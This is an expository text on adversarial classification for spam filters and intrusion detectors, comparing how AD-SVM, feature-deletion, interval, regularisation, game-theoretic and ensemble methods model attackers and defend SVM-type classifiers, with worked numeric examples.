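Accuracy also doesn't show which attacks a detector misses. *Intrusion Detection Systems Using Adaptive Regression Splines* divided traffic into normal connections and four types of attack. It found that ordinary SVMs did worse than another method on the two most severe types, in which an outsider gains access to a machine or a user gains administrator rights.

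Averaging over all thresholds does not solve the problem either. AUROC, a common measure of this kind, is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign flow. Zaro found that XGBoost had a high AUROC of 0.949 on port scans it had not seen in training, but caught only 10% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%.

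## Other ways to limit or price the attacker

AD-SVM limits how far each feature of a malicious point can move and trains against the most damaging displacement within those limits. Other researchers limit how many features the attacker can change, or how far he can move a point in total. Other methods penalize changes, so the attacker weighs the penalty for each one against what he gains. These choices determine which weights the learner has to give up and how much accuracy it loses when nobody attacks.

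### Five limits on one filter

In the two-feature example, the malicious point is at (0.8, 0.3), the benign point is at (0.2, 0.7), and the score is sales vocabulary minus office vocabulary. The table shows the worst positions under five limits. In the restrained row, both constants are 1.

| Limit | Worst malicious position | Score | Worst benign position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No movement | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.5 | (0.2, 0.7) | −0.5 |
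| Free-range, Cf = 0.3 | (0.56, 0.51) | 0.05 | (0.2, 0.7) | −0.5 |
| Restrained | (0.56, 0.54) | 0.02 | (0.2, 0.7) | −0.5 |
| Each feature moves by up to 0.2 | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.1 | (0.4, 0.5) | −0.1 |
| Point moves a distance of up to 0.2 | (0.66, 0.44) | 0.22 | (0.34, 0.56) | −0.22 |
| Adversary deletes one feature | (0, 0.3) | −0.3 | (0.2, 0) | 0.2 |

The last three limits come from research that also covers noise and failing sensors. These can affect any case, so the benign point moves too. A limit of 0.2 per feature allows more movement than a limit of 0.2 on the total distance, and the difference grows with the number of features. With the 57 features of Spambase, a point that moves by 0.2 in every feature covers a total distance of 1.5.

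Deletion does the most damage in this example. The malicious point can lie at either end of the line from (0, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.3), and the benign point at either end of the line from (0.2, 0) to (0.2, 0.7). The two lines cross at (0.2, 0.3), so no choice of weights gives a straight boundary that separates them. Min-max training on these two points therefore sets both weights to zero. A learner can defend against deletion only if other features provide the same evidence.

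### Deleting features

*Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) trains an SVM against an adversary who can set up to K features of each point to zero. For a fixed classifier, the adversary zeroes the K features with the largest values of y·w_j·x_j, since these contribute most to the correct answer. The sum of these values replaces t_i in the worst-case hinge loss. As in AD-SVM, duality turns the training problem into a quadratic program.

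This penalises reliance on a few strong features. If three suspicious words share the weight evenly, deleting one removes only a third of their combined contribution. AD-SVM does not favour even weights, because its adversary can change every feature at once.

The deletion model covers a spammer who removes "free" completely, which the free-range model excludes at any Cf below 1. But it doesn't cover a spammer who adds "meeting", since the adversary can only set values to zero. The learner gets some indirect protection because the adversary can also delete "meeting" from legitimate mail, which makes a large negative weight on that word risky. Neither model is always more conservative, since the deletion model allows complete changes to a few features and the free-range model allows partial changes to all of them.

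On Spambase, Globerson and Roweis trained on 50 emails and deleted up to 50 features from the test emails. Their learner made fewer errors than an ordinary SVM, even with nothing deleted. On 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox, it did better than the SVM up to about 20 deletions, after which both learners did no better than giving every email the same label. These tests were easier than the attack assumed in training, because Globerson and Roweis deleted features at random. They also chose K using held-out emails with the same number of deletions as the test emails, so K was tuned to the strength of the attack.

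Globerson and Roweis considered a milder adversary who must delete the same K features from every point. This would model a broken sensor or a word that goes out of use. The problem is still convex, but they found no efficient way to solve it when K is large, because finding the worst set of features means comparing all possible sets.

### Features of unequal value

Under a limit of K deletions, every feature is equally easy to remove. *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features* (Dekel, Shamir and Xiao, 2009) instead gives feature j a value v_j and lets the adversary delete any set of features whose total value is at most N. The adversary can't delete a feature with a value above N, and deleting a feature with a value of 0 uses none of this limit.

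Their learner also requires a higher score when the adversary deletes less. Let V be the total value of all features and P = V − N. To avoid a loss, a point whose remaining features have value V′ must score at least V′/P on the correct side. With ten features of value 1 and N = 2, an intact message needs a score of 1.25, and one with two features missing needs a score of 1. Training therefore accounts for mild attacks as well as the worst one, whereas the AD-SVM objective counts only the worst.

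Listing every possible deletion is impractical because, with 57 features and up to five deletions, each email would need more than 4 million constraints. Dekel and colleagues derived a linear program whose size grows only with the number of training points times the number of features. It is exact if every v_j is 0 or 1, and otherwise an approximation with a proven error bound. Its running time still grows with the square of the number of features, so they also offer a faster modified Perceptron, which seemed slightly less accurate in their tests.

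Dekel and colleagues cap the size of the largest weight instead of penalising ‖w‖². This spreads the weight over more features, which is also why the infinity-norm SVM did well in the tests by Demontis and colleagues. However, the learner may have to use weak features, and spreading the weight helps only if the attacker can't easily change all the features.

### Interval data

The closest relative of the free-range attack is a 2003 method by El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis for interval data, where the learner knows only a range for each feature of each training point. Zhou and colleagues explain in their survey that it minimises the worst-case loss over these hyper-rectangles, which are boxes in any number of dimensions. (Globerson and Roweis call the regions ellipsoidal, but boxes fit the term "interval data".)

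The free-range attack also gives each malicious point a box of possible positions. The learner calculates the box's limits from each feature's overall range and Cf, whereas with interval data it receives the limits along with the data, for example from a known measurement error. AD-SVM also treats benign points as fixed, while an interval method can attach a box to any point.

A measurement error is usually symmetric, but the free-range box is lopsided. Let m_j be the midpoint of feature j's range and R_j its width. The free-range interval for x_j has its centre at

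x_j + Cf·(m_j − x_j)

and extends Cf·R_j/2 to either side. For the point at 0.8 with a range from 0 to 1 and Cf = 0.3, the centre is 0.71 and the interval runs from 0.56 to 0.86. A free-range learner is therefore an interval learner that first moves every malicious training point a fraction Cf of the way to the middle of the feature box.

This first step changes the penalty. If every point had a symmetric interval with the same half-width h_j, the worst-case score would fall by Σ_j h_j·|w_j|, regardless of the point's position. In the free-range model, the score falls further for messages that look more like spam, because they start further from the worst corner.

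### Total distance and regularisation

Limiting the total distance a point can move leads to a well-known link between robustness and regularisation, the practice of adding a penalty on the weights to avoid fitting noise. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that an SVM with a suitable penalty solves a min-max problem exactly. In the simplest case, the adversary has a single budget c for the whole training set, so that the distances he moves all the points add up to at most c. Minimising the worst-case hinge loss is then the same as minimising

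c‖w‖ + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·s(xᵢ)).

The result holds because the hinge loss rises by at most one unit for each unit that a score moves in the wrong direction, so moving the points a total distance of c can add at most c‖w‖. If no linear classifier gets every training point right, there is always a misclassified point, and the adversary reaches that maximum by moving that point alone by c.

An ordinary SVM penalises ½‖w‖² instead of ‖w‖, but if the solution w of the problem above is not zero, an ordinary SVM with C = ‖w‖/c has the same solution. Standard training on data that a line can't separate therefore already protects against a small shared disturbance, and lowering C typically protects against a larger one.

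The theorem requires that the training data not be separable, because otherwise some classifiers keep every point beyond the margin and the adversary uses up part of his budget before causing any loss. The set of possible disturbances must be bounded, include the option of leaving a point unmoved, and allow equally damaging moves in opposite directions. This set must be the same for every point, and the points must share the budget.

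AD-SVM violates the last three of these conditions. Its malicious points can usually move further in one direction than the opposite one, the limits differ between points, and the points have no shared budget. Lowering C therefore can't reproduce AD-SVM, whose adversary moves one class toward the other.

Xu and colleagues argue that giving every point its own budget makes a classifier too conservative, because it assumes that the worst case happens to every point at once. A sample of 230 emails from Spambase contains about 91 spam messages, so if each could move a distance c, the added loss could reach about 91c‖w‖. The objection is persuasive for random measurement errors, which rarely all point the same way, but it is weaker for spam, because a spammer can apply a useful trick to every message.

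Torkamani and Lowd (2014), in *On Robustness and Regularization of Structural Support Vector Machines*, extended the link between robustness and regularization to classifiers that predict several related labels together. Forghani and Sadoghi (2013), in *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"*, gave a counterexample to another theorem by Xu and colleagues, which relates changes in the original data to changes in the space that a kernel creates. The counterexample does not concern the linear result above.

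### Making the attacker pay

Every model so far lets the attacker make any change within the limit without penalty and forbids everything beyond it. In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer proposed a game that penalises the attacker for changing the data. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, the attacker minimises the sum of this penalty and a loss that depends on the classifier's predictions. The learner moves first and minimises its own prediction loss, which weights missed malicious cases more heavily. The game is not zero-sum because the learner doesn't gain from the attacker's penalty.

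A simple version shows how a price affects the weights. Suppose the attacker wants a low score and pays (k/2)·δ² to move a feature by δ. He minimises

w·δ + (k/2)·δ²,

so he chooses δ = −w/k, and the score falls by w²/k. With k = 10, he lowers a feature by 0.1 if its weight is 1 and by 0.3 if its weight is 3, which reduces the score by 0.1 and 0.9. A free-range attacker who can lower the feature by 0.24 does so at either weight, reducing the score by 0.24 and 0.72. The priced attacker leaves features with small weights almost alone, so the learner can keep using them. AD-SVM's penalty is proportional to the weight, and can make it worthwhile to drop a weak feature altogether.

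The learner's problem is harder to solve, however, because the attacker's loss is not the negative of the learner's, so the worst case can no longer replace the attacker's choice. Zhou and colleagues report that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Brückner and Scheffer solved a special case in which features can take any value and the attacker's loss is smooth and convex. They tried three losses for the attacker, and the model with a logistic loss was more robust than the baselines.

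### Are zero-sum limits too pessimistic?

Kantarcioglu and Xi call min-max solutions too pessimistic because these solutions don't account for the adversary's goals. In *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, Li and Vorobeychik (2018) call zero-sum models overly conservative, particularly when the learner uses a loss such as the hinge, which overstates the number of errors.

The one-feature filter illustrates their point. An ordinary SVM puts the boundary at 0.5 and gives the feature a weight of 3.3. Suppose a spammer gains 1 if his message gets through and loses 2 for each unit he moves it. He will move it from 0.8 to as low as 0.3 if he has to, but he stops just below 0.5, where the hinge loss is about 1. A zero-sum attacker with the same reach moves it to 0.3, where the loss is 1.67. The filter makes one mistake in both cases, but the zero-sum learner assigns it a much higher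 loss and may give up more accuracy on legitimate mail to reduce that loss.

The usual objection is that the learner seldom knows the attacker's costs. Zhou and colleagues say in their paper on relevance vector machines that attackers are seldom optimal and that their knowledge and resources are hard to assess. If each unit of movement costs the spammer 1 instead of 2, he can reach any value from 0.8 down to 0, and a boundary at 0.25, which seemed safe, fails.

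But a limit has the same problem. In the example, the spammer's reach is the value of success divided by the cost per unit, and a learner who sets Cf has to guess that reach directly. This takes one guess instead of two, but the guess is no better informed. Prices are most useful when the learner has evidence about them, such as the market rate for the links that a web spammer buys.

### When the attacker moves first

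A spam filter's owner can retrain it after seeing new spam, which reverses the order of the game so that the attacker moves first. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton modelled this in 2011, and Kantarcioglu and Xi summarise the method. The attacker applies a transformation T to all his data, and the learner observes the result and trains the best classifier against it. The attacker anticipates this response, so he chooses the T that brings him the most profit after the learner has adapted. In a zero-sum game, the learner does at least as well by moving second as by committing first.

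In the model, both sides know each other's payoffs. The attacker's best choice has no simple formula, so the method searches for it. It generates transformed data, retrains the classifier, estimates the profit from the malicious cases that still get through, and then tries a nearby transformation. The search sometimes accepts a worse transformation to avoid getting stuck, but does so less often as it proceeds.

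Kantarcioglu and Xi used three features to show why the learner should look at the final outcome. For legitimate cases, each feature is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The attacker multiplies all his values by the same number. His profit per undetected case starts at 1 and falls by the stated penalty for each unit of change. The initial error rates in the table follow from the distributions.

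| Malicious mean | Penalty per unit | Error before the attack | Error at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3.5 | 0.45 | 11% | 13% |
| 4 | 0 | 7% | 23% |

The feature that best separates the classes before the attack is the worst afterward, because the attacker can change it without penalty. The feature with the highest penalty barely deteriorates, but it started with a higher error. The middle feature is the best choice, but identifying it requires both the initial errors and the penalties.

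Even the free feature remains somewhat useful to the classifier. Multiplying by 0.25 gives malicious cases the legitimate mean but also reduces their standard deviation to 0.25, so the retrained classifier can look for values unusually close to the mean. A free-range attacker with Cf = 1 could have made the feature useless. The milder result therefore depends on the narrow set of transformations as well as on the learner's chance to retrain.

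Under the model, a defence's success depends on the learner's payoff, not on how much malicious data gets through. Kantarcioglu and Xi argue that undetected cases may be harmless if the attacker had to make them very similar to legitimate ones. This measure suits spam filtering, where some misses are acceptable while the filter adapts, but not intrusion detection, where the first miss could be a serious breach.

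### Swapping one feature for another

Distance is a poor guide to cost when an attacker can replace a word with a synonym or a misspelling. Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, modelled this for binary features, which record whether a word is present. Their spammer starts with his ideal message and uses a limited number of test messages to look for the lowest-cost version that the filter passes. If he finds none within his maximum cost, he sends the original.

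Suppose a filter gives "free" a weight of 2 and "gratis" a weight of 0, and sets b to −1. A message with "free" scores 1. Replacing the word with "gratis" lowers the score to −1 and hardly changes the offer. A distance-based cost treats this as two changes, a removal and an addition, but Li and Vorobeychik treat it as a single substitution. Their first remedy is to merge such words into one feature that records whether any of them is present, so that the message scores 1 with either word.

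Li and Vorobeychik also found that choosing a small set of informative words makes a filter easier to evade, because the attacker can substitute more words that the filter doesn't use. They trained four kinds of classifier, including a linear SVM, on Enron emails with between 5 and 1,000 words. The number of words that gave the lowest error was higher under attack than without one.

Their second remedy trains a linear classifier directly against these spammers. Its L1 penalty normally leaves few weights nonzero, but the attack model counteracts this. On the Ling-spam emails, the classifier used more words when the spammer was allowed more test messages. In the 2014 comparison, which did not include AD-SVM, it had lower error than an ordinary SVM and two of Brückner and Scheffer's learners on all three data sets. Merging synonyms alone often beat Brückner and Scheffer's learners on the Enron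 emails but did relatively poorly on Ling-spam.

The exact training problem is very large because it has to represent each attacker's best response. Li and Vorobeychik reduced it by grouping the spam into 100 clusters and adding possible attacks only as they became relevant. In 2018 they proposed a simpler procedure. It trains a classifier, generates the attacks that would evade it, adds them to the training data and repeats until no new attacks appear, which usually took 5 to 20 rounds. They proved that when the procedure stops, it has minimised an upper bound on the loss under attack. It works with any classifier and almost any attack model, so it could be used with prices, substitutions or rules about valid messages.

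### Several learners for unknown attackers

All of these methods train against one description of the attacker, or one description for each malicious point. The authors of AD-SVM later looked for ways to combine several learners. Their ensemble from 2012 uses relevance vector machines, which resemble SVMs with kernels but attach a probability to each prediction. The similarity between two points is

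K(x, x′) = exp(−Σ_j η_j·(x_j − x′_j)²),

where each feature has its own constant η_j. If η_j is close to zero, the classifier ignores feature j, much as if the attacker had given every point the same value for it. Training alternates between fitting the classifier and changing these constants so that malicious points look less malicious. The ensemble keeps models that are sufficiently more certain about malicious training points than about benign ones, and takes a majority vote.

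This is closer to deletion than to either AD-SVM attack, because a change to η_j affects the feature in every point. Unlike AD-SVM, it allows a curved boundary. It also doesn't guarantee protection against the worst case, because training takes small local steps and may miss the most damaging change.

The ensemble's results were mixed. On Spambase, its error rose from 32% at f_attack = 0.1 to 38% at 0.9. It beat the ordinary SVM throughout, but a one-class SVM did better up to 0.5. On web spam, the ensemble's error at f_attack = 0.5 was 34%, compared with 45% for a single ordinary relevance vector machine and 56% for an SVM. At 0.7, its error reached 49%, worse than the 39% from flagging every page.

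In 2014, Zhou and Kantarcioglu applied a similar idea to a hierarchical mixture of experts, which Li and Vorobeychik describe as an extension like AD-SVM. A mixture of experts combines several classifiers and weights each one according to the input. The experts can therefore specialise in different kinds of message, but an attacker who knows the model can work out which experts will judge his message.

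In Zhou and Kantarcioglu's nested game, published in 2016, the learner picks a classifier at random for each prediction. According to the survey by Zhou and colleagues, the learner solves a separate game at the lower level against each type of attacker, such as a mild one, an aggressive one, or one who also changes benign data. Each game produces a complete classifier. The learner doesn't know which type it will face, so at the upper level it calculates the probability with which to use each classifier.

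Suppose one filter flags messages with "free", another flags messages with "winner", and a spammer can remove only one of these words from his message. He always gets through if he knows which filter is in use, but only half the time if the learner chooses between them at random for each message. Choosing at random also lets the learner avoid committing to the most conservative classifier when most attackers are mild.

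A single classifier can sometimes do better. In this example, a linear filter that flags any message with either word catches the spam every time. It also flags every legitimate message with one of the words, while the random choice flags such a message half the time. More generally, because the hinge loss is convex, a classifier that uses the average weights and average b never has a higher hinge loss than the random mixture has in expectation, whatever the attacker does. Randomising over linear classifiers can therefore reduce the number of errors, but it can't improve the worst-case hinge loss that AD-SVM minimises.

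The published AD-SVM results also show that mixing two classifiers can be less accurate than using one with an intermediate setting. On web spam, an even mixture of the ordinary SVM and the restrained learner with Cξ = 0.9 would have an accuracy of about 0.85 without an attack and 0.59 at f_attack = 0.7. The restrained learner with Cξ = 0.5 scored 0.855 and 0.641. However, these attacks did not adapt to the classifier, so the comparison leaves out the main reason to randomise.

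Randomising also protects less when attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, an intruder who can make five attempts has a 97% chance of getting through at least once. A spammer who sends a million copies can expect about half of them to arrive.

The nested game still requires guesses about the attacker, though it replaces a single guess with a list of attacker types and an estimate of how common each one is. This helps if the real attacker resembles one of those types. But if every classifier in the mixture came from restrained training with Cδ = 1, none would have been trained against a spammer who adds words that his message lacked, and choosing among them at random would not fix this.
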